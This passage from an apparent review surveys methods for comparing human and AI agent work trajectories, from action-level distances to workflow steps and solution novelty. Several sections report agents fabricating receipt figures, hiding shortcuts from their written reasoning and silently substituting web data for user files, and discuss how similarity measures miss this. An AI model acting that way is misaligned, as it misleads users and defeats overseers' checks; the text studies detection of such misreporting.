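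$$d_{\mathrm{type}}=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\|M)},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2, so that the distance runs from 0 to 1. The second is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence:

$$d_{\mathrm{edit}}=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}.$$

The third collects the pairs of successive actions in each sequence into sets $B(x)$ and $B(y)$ and measures how little they overlap:

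$$d_{\mathrm{pair}}=1-\frac{|B(x)\cap B(y)|}{|B(x)\cup B(y)|}.$$

The last is the share of tasks on which the two solvers begin with different actions.

Suppose that in the receipts task, the typist on route (a) opens a receipt and types its figures, five times. Route (c) consists of writing a script, running it and opening five images to check the rows. Routes (d) and (e) consist of writing a script and running it. For these action types, the measures give the following distances from route (d), the unchecked script.

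| Compared with (d) | Action types | Edit distance | Action pairs | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (e) script with invented figures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) script with a check | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (a) typing from the receipts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the measures detect the check in route (c). None of them detects the fabrication in route (e), because the action types don't cover what the script contains. Repeating the measurement gives the same zeros, since a fixed rule finds only what its author thought to look for.

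Fujikawa and colleagues ran 100 language models in one scaffold on four sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. To test whether they could predict which models act alike without running them on the tasks, they gave each model the same 500 recorded runs and measured the probability it assigned to each recorded action. They then took each model's five nearest neighbours by these probabilities and checked whether the neighbours' own runs were alike.

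In ALFWorld, the neighbours' edit distances were 0.88 standard deviations smaller than those to the remaining models, compared with 0.65 for neighbours with the most similar success rates. All four measures gave the same ordering there, so the recorded actions contain information about models that their scores don't. In the other three environments, the two kinds of neighbour were about equally close. The distances on action types, whole sequences and action pairs were also stable, with correlations of at least 0.85 between two random halves of the tasks. But each model attempted each task only once, so the study didn't measure how much a model's runs vary.

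The probabilities that models assign to actions allow a comparison without an abstraction map. For eight of the models, Fujikawa and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between complete trajectories by having each model compute the probability of the actions in every other model's runs. A lack of matching raw logs doesn't make the divergence infinite, because it is calculated from the probability of each action, not from a count of matching logs. This method can't be used for people, because nobody can directly read the probability that an office worker would have clicked elsewhere.

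### People and agents at the same desktop

The two logs must describe actions at the same level of detail before fixed rules can be used to compare a person with an agent. Typing "invoice" takes a person seven key presses but an agent only one command. In their study of the simulated computer user COGENT, Chi and colleagues merge a person's consecutive key presses into a single text entry and nearby scroll movements into a single scroll, using a cutoff of 0.75 seconds between events. They drop mouse movements that do nothing and sort the remaining actions into eight classes: click, double click, right click, drag, scroll, text entry, single key and key combination.

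COGENT's mix of action classes was closest to the people's, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.272. The distance was 0.370 for an ordinary computer-use agent, 0.418 for the same agent with instructions to behave like a human user, and 0.389 for the voting agent. The instructions therefore did not make the agent measurably more humanlike, at least in its mix of action classes.

The ratio of about 2 for the order of actions in the previous section is an average of ratios calculated separately for each task. Dividing COGENT's average distance from people (0.511) by the average human-human distance (0.344) gives only 1.49. The description "twice as far from people as people are from one another" therefore depends partly on whether one divides before or after averaging.

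It depends on the length rule too. Chi and colleagues cut both sequences to the length $L$ of the shorter one before comparing them:

$$d_{\mathrm{seq}}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x_{1:L},\,y_{1:L})}{L}.$$

An agent that makes one correct click and gives up then has a distance of 0 from a person who makes the same click and 29 further actions. The formula of Fujikawa and colleagues gives a distance of 0.97. The difference matters in practice because the human sequences averaged about 30 actions, while those of COGENT and the two agents without voting averaged between 16 and 19. COGENT completed 24 of the 43 tasks, and the other two completed fewer. Chi and colleagues warn that a run that ends too early can score well, and they report lengths and outcomes alongside the distances.

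They ran a second test in which runs cannot drift apart. At each step, the agent sees the screen the person saw and predicts the person's next action, and the recording then continues with what the person actually did. COGENT predicted 59.8 percent of 1,208 actions exactly, against 52.2 percent for the ordinary agent. For 82 of these decisions, annotators had listed other actions that would also have worked, and on these both agents chose a workable action 61.0 percent of the time. Among those workable choices, COGENT matched the person's own choice in 32.0 percent of cases and the ordinary agent in 18.0 percent, though with so few decisions the difference could be chance. Choosing a workable action and matching the person's choice are separate abilities, and a test of next actions can score both.

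### Leaving out what every solver must do

Similarity scores can be high just because a task leaves little choice. Every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes such calls before comparing models. It counts a tool as mandatory on a task if every model that succeeded used it, and as optional if only some did. Its score for tool choice is the share of optional tools that two models either both use or both skip.

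Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks. In one exchange of goods, Claude and Kimi-K2 first looked the customer up by email, while GPT-5 searched by name and postcode without trying email first. Including the mandatory tools raised the similarity scores of models from other companies by 12.2 percentage points on average. Removing those tools can only merge descriptions that were distinct, yet it increased the measured difference because the denominator shrank, as can happen when edit distance is divided by length.

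Which tools count as mandatory depends on the models in the sample, because a tool becomes optional if one more model succeeds without it. The same calculation on successful human recordings would separate the steps everyone took from those that were a matter of habit, but the result would also depend on how many people the researcher recorded.

Two further scores describe how agents order their calls and how they reuse earlier results, and Yang and colleagues call the average of all three action graph similarity. For the reuse score, a language model checks whether a value in one call really came from an earlier result, so the method still depends on a judge model. The published formula also shows that this score can miss large differences in how often agents reuse results. It takes the cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of two vectors, between lists of three numbers: the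 share of calls that reuse earlier results, the length of the longest chain of reuse, and the share of reused results that feed several later calls. Chain length can be 4 or more, while the shares never exceed 1, so chain length dominates the score. An agent with the values (0.2, 4, 0) and one with (0.9, 4, 0.5) have a similarity of 0.98, although the first reuses results in a fifth of its calls and the second in nine-tenths.

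### The scaffold objection

A log shows what a solver did with particular tools. If one scaffold has a search function and another has only a command line, the same model will leave different logs, and anyone comparing the recorded actions may mistake a difference between tools for a difference between solvers.

Translating the logs into a shared vocabulary removes part of the problem. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 runs on SWE-Bench Verified from 126 combinations of model and scaffold. They sorted 184 kinds of command and tool call into six categories: exploration, modification, test, navigation, utility and unknown. Running the search command `grep` and calling a scaffold's own search function both count as exploration. The automatic labels agreed well with human labels on 500 turns (kappa above 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and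 1 is perfect agreement).

Even after the translation, Ma and colleagues found large differences between scaffolds on every feature of the actions they measured, using three models that each appeared in six to eight scaffolds. Some of these differences may only reflect how scaffolds record their runs. In most scaffolds a turn is one call to the model, but in a scaffold with a fixed sequence of stages, a turn is a whole stage, such as locating the fault. Ma and colleagues therefore avoid comparing raw turn counts across the two designs.

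The same label can also mean different things for different agents. In 47 of the combinations, runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed, while in 48, runs with more errors were. Errors may be a sign of persistence in an agent that edits and tests in a tight loop, but in one that explores at length they may mean that it is lost.

Ma and colleagues report that the scaffold explains 64 percent of the variation between combinations in how the average number of turns relates to success, and the model family explains 10 percent. These figures do not cover variation in the number of turns itself. Because there were so many different scaffolds, even randomly shuffled scaffold labels explained 33 percent on average across the features tested. The scaffold's 64 percent is well above that, but comparing it with the model family's 10 percent exaggerates the scaffold's lead.

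TraceProbe's results also support the objection. Failed runs missed the successful run's functions in 42.6 and 52.4 percent of comparisons when only the scaffold changed, and in 17.0 to 20.0 percent when only the model changed. With GPT-5.4, Codex made 41 tool calls on the typical task and resolved 78.4 percent of tasks, while OpenCode made 22 and resolved 64.2 percent. But changing the scaffold affected file selection far less with Opus 4.6 than with GPT-5.4 (the general figures are 18.6 and 93.0 percent). The scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model, and an analyst can't remove it by subtracting a constant amount.

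Recorded actions still carry information about the model when the scaffold is constant. The 100 models that Fujikawa and colleagues studied shared one scaffold but acted differently. In the cleanest test, Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 200 of Claude's runs, so that only the model changed. The small model's action graph similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A general measure of graph similarity rose by about 0.2 for both, so not every fixed rule can distinguish imitation of one model from general improvement. The test covered only one student model and one teacher.

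The objection matters more for claims about models than for claims about agents. An agent is a model and a scaffold together, so if Codex and OpenCode lead the same model to different files, the two agents really do differ, but it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to the model.

The problem is harder with people, because nobody can put a person inside Codex. Chi and colleagues come close to equal conditions, since their agents and people used the same desktop with a mouse and keyboard. But the human recordings contain no double clicks or right clicks. People surely made some, and the recorder presumably stored them as something else. Every double click by an agent therefore counts as something no person did. The human-human baseline doesn't correct this, because the same software recorded everyone in it, so the mismatch inflates only the measured distance between agents and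 people. Merging single, double and right clicks into one class would show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch, and recording the agents' input with the same software as the people's would remove it.

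## The case for comparing steps by their purpose

A person typing figures from photographed receipts and an agent writing a script to read them would have almost no actions in common, even if the same software recorded both. Yet both may be trying to get the figures out of the photographs. Researchers who think this shared purpose matters more than the difference in actions compare workflow steps and their sub-goals instead of single actions.

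A key press reveals little about its purpose. Someone who presses "e" may be writing a report, renaming a file or searching for an email, and the log entry is the same each time. An accountant would describe a morning's work by saying that the March invoices now match the payments, and a colleague who takes over needs to know which invoices are left. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that one movement can fall under many descriptions. A description of the sub-goal, such as matching invoices to payments, can fit both a person who clicks and an AI agent that writes code.

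The approach comes from process mining, which reconstructs how organisations work from the event logs of their software. *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques* (Tax, Sidorova and colleagues, 2016) explains that very detailed logs produce "spaghetti" diagrams too tangled to interpret, so analysts first group the events into higher-level activities.

Grouping events by purpose requires looking at their context, because the same type of event can serve different purposes. In an example from Tax and colleagues, a sensor registers that someone has opened the cupboard where the cups are. The person may be about to eat or to take medicine, and only the neighbouring events, such as opening the cutlery drawer or the medicine cabinet, show which. A rule that relabels events one at a time has to give the cupboard event the same label in both cases.

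### From recordings to workflow steps

The fullest attempt to compare people and agents this way is a study by Wang and colleagues, published in October 2025. Its 16 tasks cover data analysis, engineering, computation and administration, writing, and design, and range from matching invoices to designing a company's landing page. The 48 human trajectories come from professionals who could use any software, including AI tools. The 64 agent trajectories come from four agents that each attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

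The human recordings averaged 5,831 actions. Wang and colleagues merged consecutive key presses and consecutive scrolls, and counted two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click. This cut the average to 981. The agents averaged 34, so the human recordings still had about 29 times as many actions.

To find the steps, they first compared each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel. A sharp change, such as a switch from a browser to a code editor, marked a possible boundary. Pixel comparison alone produces too many boundaries, because the picture also changes when someone just zooms in on a page. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore merged neighbouring segments that belonged together. For example, adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders became a single step of formatting a data sheet. Other kinds of logs require different clues. De Leoni and Dundar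 (2019), in *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, divided 335,655 events from a Dutch website for job seekers wherever a visitor paused for longer than a set time.

The judge model then named the sub-goal of each segment and combined neighbouring sub-goals into larger ones until it reached the whole task. Creating a presentation about stocks, for example, includes setting up the software and making the slides, and those steps eventually break down into clicks and key presses. Wang and colleagues found that the larger goals were more accurate when the model summarised the smaller ones than when it worked from the top down. The resulting hierarchy lets researchers compare the same pair of trajectories at several levels.

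The published instruction for merging segments is narrower than this account suggests. The model judges only whether two screens show the same program in front. It would therefore merge entering figures in Excel with checking totals in Excel. But it would separate reading a receipt in an image viewer from typing the receipt's total into Excel, although most people would call those one step. The later summarising may correct some of these splits, but the first division depends at least as much on which window is in front as on the purpose of the work.

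Boundaries between steps are hard to settle. If someone opens the Save As dialog and then changes the file's format, the click that opens the dialog could end one step or begin the next. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, who also use a model to divide recordings into methods, inspected 136 errors where the model's labels differed from a human annotator's. In 93.4 percent of them, the model and the annotator had grouped the actions differently. In the other 6.6 percent, they had drawn the same boundaries but chosen different methods.

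Wang and colleagues had the judge model check the finished steps in two ways.

| Check | Human steps (%) | Agent steps (%) | Agreement with human judgement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the stated sub-goal | 92.8 | 95.6 | 0.637 |
| Step is distinct from its neighbours | 83.8 | 98.1 | 0.781 |

The scores are high, but about one human step in six failed the second check, compared with one agent step in fifty. People switch between windows, go back to reread the instructions and click on things by accident, so their recordings are harder to divide cleanly. Some of the measured difference between people and agents could therefore come from untidy human steps, especially at finer depths. The first check is also lenient, because the model is told to accept any attempt to make progress towards the goal, and even a step with no recorded actions.

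### Agreement at the top level

To compare two workflows, the judge model pairs steps that serve the same sub-goal, and the researchers then correct the pairs by hand. Several small steps can match one large one. The match rate is the share of all steps, in both workflows together, that have a partner:

$$\text{match rate}=\frac{\text{matched steps in A}+\text{matched steps in B}}{\text{all steps in A}+\text{all steps in B}}.$$

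Suppose a person takes six steps and an agent takes four. The person's first two steps correspond to the agent's first, and two more of the person's steps each match a different one of the agent's. Four of the person's steps and three of the agent's are matched, so the match rate is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent.

People and agents shared 83.0 percent of their steps, and 99.8 percent of the matched steps came in the same order. People who worked without AI shared 84.0 percent of their steps with one another, so by this measure agents differed from people only slightly more than people differed among themselves. The figure for order is less impressive than it looks, because many tasks leave little choice of order. For example, a person or agent has to open a dataset before charting it.

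The study's appendix breaks the comparison down, and there the agreement is less general.

| Workflows compared | Match rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent with agent | 70.2 |
| Person with person | 83.5 |
| Person with agent, all pairs | 74.6 |
| Person working without AI with agent that reached the end | 84.4 |

The headline figure of 83.0 percent is close to the last row and well above the 74.6 percent for all pairs, which is about nine points below the human-human baseline. Unfinished work may explain much of that shortfall. Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreement among agents largely to how far each one got, and an agent stuck in a file browser can't match any of the later steps. Agents that finished seem to have gone through much the same steps as people.

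Agents could reach the end of a task without doing it well. Their average success rate was 47.3 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for people. Two workflows can match at nearly every step even when one contains the wrong numbers.

Shared instructions that list the top-level steps can't fully explain the agents' high scores, because some people with the same instructions matched other people much less than the agents did. About a quarter of the human workflows in the study involved AI tools. Workers who used AI for particular steps matched independent workers on 76.8 percent of steps. Those who handed over the whole task matched them on only 40.3 percent, because they spent their time prompting, reviewing and debugging instead of building. The percentages imply that only about three recordings were of this second kind, so the 40.3 percent figure is imprecise.

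Agreement also varied with the kind of work. It was 90.0 percent for engineering, 88.0 for computation, 84.5 for data analysis, 80.3 for writing and 72.1 for design. The design figure was not significantly above 50 percent, which Wang and colleagues treat as chance. But with only two design tasks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The choice of 50 percent is also rather arbitrary. Aligning workflows from unrelated tasks would give a measured baseline, since it would show how often the judge model finds a match where there should be none.

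The same purpose can be worded in different ways, so the match rate depends on how much of the method the labeller includes. In the design labels, for example, agents' steps included making a responsive HTML prototype, while people's included browsing templates and adjusting elements on the canvas. These labels describe tools as well as purposes. If the model had written "look for a layout" and "produce a draft" instead, more of the steps might have matched.

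### One level down

Wang and colleagues then compared the smaller steps inside each top-level step that an agent and a person had in common. They also separated people who had used programming tools for a step from people who had not.

| Agent | Match with people who programmed (%) | Match with people who did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
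| ChatGPT Agent | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Manus | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| Average | 34.9 | 7.1 |

The agents used code in 93.8 percent of cases, even for slides and logos. In one task, which involved cleaning, analysing and presenting data, they worked mainly with Python and the command line. People used Excel or a programming notebook for the data and PowerPoint or an AI slide maker for the presentation. Both the agents and the people made slides, but the smaller steps they took had little in common.

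The receipts task would probably give a similar pattern. At the top level, the typist and the honest scripts all copy figures from receipts into a sheet. One level down, the typist opens five receipts in turn and enters each total, while the agent installs a text-recognition library, writes code and runs it.

A finer description would be expected to lower agreement somewhat. The split between the two groups of people is more informative because the same agents are compared with both. Every agent matched the programmers at least three times as well as it matched the other group. Wang and colleagues conclude that workers who use the same tool, whether people or agents, tend to converge in the details. On that view, much of the apparent difference between humans and machines at this level of detail comes from the difference between programming and clicking.

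Excluding one agent, OpenHands running GPT-4o, lowers the average for programmers from 34.9 to 26.5 percent. The comparison also leaves out unmatched top-level steps, where the workflows presumably differed most.

The study reports that people match one another on about 84 percent of top-level steps, but it gives no corresponding figure for the smaller steps. Two Excel users might agree on 70 percent of those, or on 20 percent. Without that figure, we can tell from the 7.1 percent match that the agents were far from these people, but not whether they were further than people usually are from one another. Comparing people who programmed with people who didn't would be particularly useful, because it could show how much of the gap remains after accounting for the tool.

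These agents date from 2025, so their match rates and success rates are out of date. The effect of depth is more likely to last. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found it again in October 2026 with different recordings and a fixed vocabulary. In their comparison, most of the gap between the agent and people disappeared at the level of methods. Anyone who wants current rates can repeat the original analysis with the software, which is public according to Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

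### Using steps to divide the work

Steps also have practical uses that key presses lack. Wang and colleagues gave the workflow of a person who had done the task properly to the agent that had invented figures for the receipts. The agent then viewed the images one at a time, extracted the figures, collected them in an Excel file and got the answer right. A recording of the person's clicks would have been little help to an agent that mostly writes programs.

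In another task, Manus failed because it couldn't navigate the folders. A person found the files, and the agent then completed the analysis. Together they took 68.7 percent less time than the person needed alone. Giving the agent a human workflow did not help here, apparently because its difficulty was in carrying out one of the steps rather than in working out what they were.

Both are single demonstrations, but they support the view in a way that similarity scores don't. If a sub-goal means the same to both, one can take over where the other stops. They also show the limits of the description, since an agent can have a correct list of steps and still be unable to perform them.

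### When the label repeats the instruction

The main objection is Wang and colleagues' own finding that a step label often just restates what the user asked for, as it did for the agent that invented the receipt data. This happens because agents rarely mention departing from the request, and the judge model relies partly on what they write. Agents can also leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning.

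In a second, less blatant case, an agent had to write a report from company filings that the user supplied as PDFs. It had trouble extracting the numbers, so it searched the web for the filings and used those instead. A label such as "collect figures from the company reports" would fit both the user's files and the ones the agent found. The replacement may do no harm when the filings are public, but with a company's private accounts it could put someone else's numbers into the report.

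The quality check described above would probably pass both steps, since it accepts actions that only attempt to reach the goal. Looking at smaller steps may not help either, if the same model labels them from the same misleading account. At the top level, the invented receipts could therefore raise an agent's measured similarity to people, because the agent appears to have done what the careful workers did.

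Wang and colleagues suggest either training agents to disclose when they have departed from the instructions, or having the labelling model compare what a step was supposed to do with what the actions did. The second repair is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent to report its own departures. For the receipts, the model would have to trace where each number in the script came from. A number typed directly into the code, rather than taken from a receipt, would then show that the label was wrong.

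### Steps with their evidence attached

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes steps in a form that makes such a check easier. The paper studies agent skills, bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. A skill that helps a strong model can be useless to a weaker one, because the strong model fills in steps that the instructions leave out. To find those steps, the paper compares the two models' runs on the same task.

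A language model turns each run into a list of procedure nodes, one for each step. Each node has one of six fixed roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short free-text tag for the particular technique. Each node also includes the code the agent ran, the output it saw and a statement of what counted as finishing the step. The code and output are copied word for word from the log, so a reader can check the labels against what happened.

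In one of their examples, a weak model edited a spreadsheet and then validated it, as a careful worker would. According to the attached output, the check found no errors in a workbook with no formulas, so it could hardly have failed. A better check would have reopened the saved file and looked at the edited cells. Both checks would count as validation if steps were labeled by role alone.

Lan and colleagues also label the two runs together, because labelling them separately can give the same technique different names. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues make the same criticism of Wang and colleagues, who labelled each trajectory independently and had to match the wordings afterwards. When there are many trajectories, labels that agree within one jointly labelled pair can still differ from those in another. A fixed vocabulary avoids this problem but captures less detail.

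The distance between two runs is a form of edit distance in which partial agreement counts. Replacing one node with another costs

$$\delta=\begin{cases}0 & \text{same role, same tag}\\ 0.5 & \text{same role, different tag}\\ 0.75 & \text{different role, same tag}\\ 1 & \text{different role, different tag,}\end{cases}$$

and adding or removing a node costs 1. The cheapest total, divided by the number of nodes in both runs, gives the distance. This scale is easy to misread. Replacing a completely different node costs 1, while removing it and adding another costs 2, so two runs of equal length can never score more than 0.5, even if they have nothing in common. A worked example in the paper, with two runs of five steps each, has a distance of 0.40, which is close to the maximum for runs of that length.

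In the receipts task, suppose that route (d), the unchecked script, has two nodes, an execute node tagged "read receipts by script" and an output node tagged "save sheet". The other routes are then at these distances from it.

| Compared with (d) | Difference in nodes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (a) typing from the receipts | different tag for the execute step | 0.5/4 = 0.125 |
| (c) script with a check | an extra validate step | 1/5 = 0.2 |
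| (e) invented figures, honest tag | different tag for the execute step | 0.5/4 = 0.125 |
| (e) invented figures, tag repeats the instruction | none | 0 |

If the tag describes the fabrication honestly, the fabrication adds to the distance, but only as much as typing instead of scripting does, and less than an added check does. If the tag just repeats the instruction, the fabrication adds nothing, because the distance is calculated only from the role and tag. The attached code would still reveal it, so anyone using such a measure to look for misconduct has to read the evidence as well as the score.

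Experiments with spreadsheet tasks show that following similar steps does not guarantee similar results. When Lan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a published skill, its distance from the stronger GPT-5.4 fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but the share of tasks it completed correctly also fell, from 48.0 to 39.5 percent. After they rewrote the skill to spell out the missing steps, the distance fell to 0.095 and the share of correct tasks rose to 51.5 percent. With the original skill, the weaker model had apparently followed the outline of the procedure without the checks and details that made it work. All the runs came from AI models, but the same encoding could describe a recording of a person if the recording included enough of what the person did and saw.

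### Taking the purpose from the recording

Some recordings are structured enough that a researcher can infer the immediate purpose of a step without asking a model to write it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 10,672 human attempts at 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in *ARCTraj*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In their interface, people select part of the grid and then move, rotate, recolour or copy it.

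Kim and colleagues pair each selected region with the operation that follows. If two people select the red square in the lower left corner and turn it blue, they have a shared intention in the study's terms, even if everything else they do differs. The pair is more specific than an operation alone, since "recolour" doesn't show which part of the grid the person was working on, but less specific than a whole solution path, which few people would share exactly.

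The recordings suggest that the pairing is reasonable. People made a single selection before 63.7 percent of operations and at most four before 91.1 percent, so they usually made a change soon after choosing a region. In a minority of cases, they looked around the grid first. A description that keeps only the last selection would discard this exploration, which might matter to someone studying how people search for a rule.

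In ARCTraj, 43.7 percent of intermediate grids appeared in more than one attempt, against 11.4 percent in an earlier dataset that logs edits to individual cells. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people converge on the same intermediate states. But the two groups also had different tools. Someone who can move a whole shape at once never produces the half-moved grids that someone editing cell by cell does. ARCTraj also has more attempts per puzzle, 25.5 against 19.8, which gives each grid more chances to reappear. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of how steps are described with the effect of the interface.

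The dataset contains no agents, so it can provide a human-human baseline but not a comparison with agents. An agent that worked through the same interface would leave the same kind of record, and its choices of region and operation could be compared with people's without written labels. Office work is harder to describe this way. A typist selects a cell before changing it, while a script may fill a thousand cells without selecting any. But both change the file, and a researcher could record which cells changed, how they changed and where the new values came from. For the receipts, this record would serve much the same purpose as the earlier description by source of the figures.

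## The case for comparing solution ideas

A list of workflow steps still reflects the order in which someone worked and how far they got, which have little to do with whether their method is new. A mathematician who finds a proof after three false starts has found the same proof as one who writes it straight down. On this view, originality lies in the method, so anyone looking for it should strip the wording, layout and order of work from finished solutions and compare what is left.

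*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with the equation $x^2-5x+6=0$. Two attempts use the same method, the quadratic formula, but are worded differently because one includes every step and the other is simplified at once. A third attempt uses a different method, factoring the left side into $(x-2)(x-3)$. A measure based on wording could easily place the first two as far apart as the first and the third.

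Without some reduction of this kind, a program could count as novel just because every variable had been renamed. Length can also mislead, since one solver may give a bare idea and another the same idea with a full plan for carrying it out. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) deals with this by reducing each answer to one core idea before scoring it. One of its tasks is to control traffic on a one-lane bridge. A language model rewrites each answer as a short account of its main mechanism, then compresses that into a single phrase stating who takes part, what they do and which rule decides the outcome. The novelty score is based on the distance between the phrase's embedding and that of the nearest known solution. For the bridge, the known solutions are a fixed timer, a switch when the queue is empty, and a fixed number of cars in each direction. This method treats long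 and short answers alike, but an answer that contains two good ideas loses one of them.

Researchers have mainly encoded solution ideas as sets of techniques, as summaries scored against a rubric, or as groups of attempts that share a plan.

### Sets of techniques

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, introduced NeoCoder, a set of 199 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. They collected 30 correct human solutions to each problem. GPT-4 then read the human and model-written programs and listed the techniques in each, choosing from a fixed list of 34 entries. If $T$ is the set of techniques in a model's program and $H$ is the set of all techniques that appear in any of the 30 human programs, the program's novelty is

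$$\frac{|T\setminus H|}{|T|},$$

the fraction of its techniques that none of the 30 people used. A program with a for loop, an if statement and recursion scores 1/3 if only the recursion is missing from the human programs. Lu and colleagues average this over all the problems.

A technique in this sense can be very small. The list includes algorithmic ideas such as dynamic programming and binary search, but also the for loop, the if statement and Python's `pass` statement, which does nothing. If the model's program uses only a for loop and an if statement, as the human programs do, its novelty is 0. Adding a `pass` that none of the 30 people used raises the novelty to 1/3, the same as adding recursion would. The list also has separate entries for "dictionary" and "hashmap", although a Python dictionary is a hash map, so GPT-4's choice of word could make a program look new.

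The formula's second weakness is that it pools the techniques of all 30 people before comparing. A program that combines two people's techniques in a way nobody had tried scores 0. Many new methods combine old ones, and this encoding misses all of them.

To push models away from their usual solutions, Lu and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 for a new program, each time forbidding another technique it had just used. GPT-4's average novelty rose from 4.5 percent with no restrictions to 15.3 percent with five, while the share of its programs that worked and obeyed the restrictions fell from 16.2 percent to zero. Because failed programs could still raise the novelty score, the study also reports a combined score that counts novelty only in successful programs. That score peaked at 1.4 percent, with one restriction.

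For a human baseline, they compared each human program with the other 29 for the same problem. The Good-Turing estimate relies on the same kind of comparison, but here it is applied to techniques instead of whole descriptions. The models' programs were only slightly more novel than people's. The comparison is somewhat uneven because every human program was correct, while about five in six of GPT-4's were not. The incorrect programs don't seem to have inflated GPT-4's novelty, though, because its published scores imply an average of about 6 percent among its correct programs. The figures come from 2024 models on the site's easiest problems, so they are weak evidence about current models.

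### A summary scored on six dimensions

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the method in its comparisons. Its benchmark has 18 tasks from engineering, science and mathematics, such as packing circles into a square or classifying images of cells. Each task has known solutions but leaves room for better ones.

The coding agent Codex reads all the code of a solution and writes a summary and a pseudocode outline. It is instructed to leave out file paths, function names and variable names. Human and agent solutions go through the same process, as they do in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), so that differences in coding style aren't mistaken for differences in method.

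GPT-5 then compares the agent's solution with a known one on six dimensions: the framing of the problem, the methodology, the architecture, the design of experiments, the algorithm and its optimisation, and the handling of data. Each gets a score $d_k$ from 0 (the same) to 4 (completely different). The distance between solution $s$ and known solution $h$ is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and the novelty of a valid solution is its distance from the nearest known one:

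$$D(s,h)=\frac{100}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{d_k(s,h)}{4},\qquad N(s)=\min_h D(s,h).$$

An invalid solution has a novelty of 0.

Because novelty is the minimum distance to any known solution, one close precedent is enough to make a solution familiar. But the precedent has to be one whole solution, so a new combination of known parts can still count as novel. Suppose two known solutions differ completely on every dimension, and an agent takes three dimensions from one and three from the other. The agent's solution is then at a distance of 50 from both, so its novelty is 50, whereas the corresponding mixture of techniques would score 0 in NeoCoder.

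The averaging is harder to defend. A solution that is completely different from its nearest precedent on one dimension and identical on the other five scores

$$\frac{100}{6}\times\frac{4+0+0+0+0+0}{4}=16.7.$$

A solution that differs slightly on four dimensions, with a 1 on each, also scores 16.7. So does one that borrows its whole method and only handles the data in a completely different way. The score therefore doesn't show whether a solution makes one major change or several small ones, or whether it has a new algorithm or new data cleaning. In practice, a new algorithm would probably score more than 16.7, because the rubric covers algorithms under both methodology and optimisation, but this extra weight is accidental. The architecture dimension also covers tools and libraries, which most supporters of this view would want to remove.

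One remedy is to weight the dimensions unequally. If methodology counted for half of the score and the other five dimensions shared the rest, a completely new methodology would score 50. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) goes further by dividing an idea into core and supporting parts and describing the purpose, mechanism and implementation of each. Two of its examples have similar implementations, since both clean laundry with tiny bubbles, but their mechanisms differ because the bubbles float dirt away in one and vibrate to shake it loose in the other. Giving more weight to core parts and mechanisms improved agreement with expert judgements of similarity by 31 percent over a comparison of embeddings. A simpler option is to score only the core training mechanism of a proposed method and ignore its standard components, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized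 Alignment Failures* (2026) does.

### Novel methods that performed badly

Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffolds MLAB, CodeAct and AIDE on ten of the tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each scaffold got three runs per task, of up to 12 hours each. No agent beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none produced a valid submission. Among valid submissions, average novelty was 56.6 for MLAB, 54.9 for CodeAct and 46.7 for AIDE. Counting failures as 0 lowers the averages to 39.6, 32.9 and 23.3, and the differences between scaffolds are not statistically significant.

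The table shows two of the tasks.

| Task | Scaffold | Best human score | Agent's shortfall | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles | CodeAct | 2.635 | 0.008 | 25.0 |
| Packing circles | AIDE | 2.635 | 0.25 | 33.3 |
| Packing circles | MLAB | 2.635 | 0.43 | 50.0 |
| Classifying cell images | AIDE | 99.76 | 99.67 | 54.2 |
| Classifying cell images | CodeAct | 99.76 | 99.67 | 83.3 |

In circle packing, the agents that came closer to the best human result used less novel methods. A cell classifier that got almost nothing right had the highest novelty score on any of the ten tasks, 83.3. The validity check covers things like whether a submission has the right format and runs, not how well it works. Zhang and colleagues accept that novelty matters only alongside performance, and they classify a very novel but much worse solution as unsuccessful exploration.

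AIDE was also told to explore more innovative ideas on three tasks, and its performance fell on all three. Its novelty rose from 33 to 58 in circle packing and from 54 to 58 in a task on sleep stages, but fell from 71 to 50 in the third.

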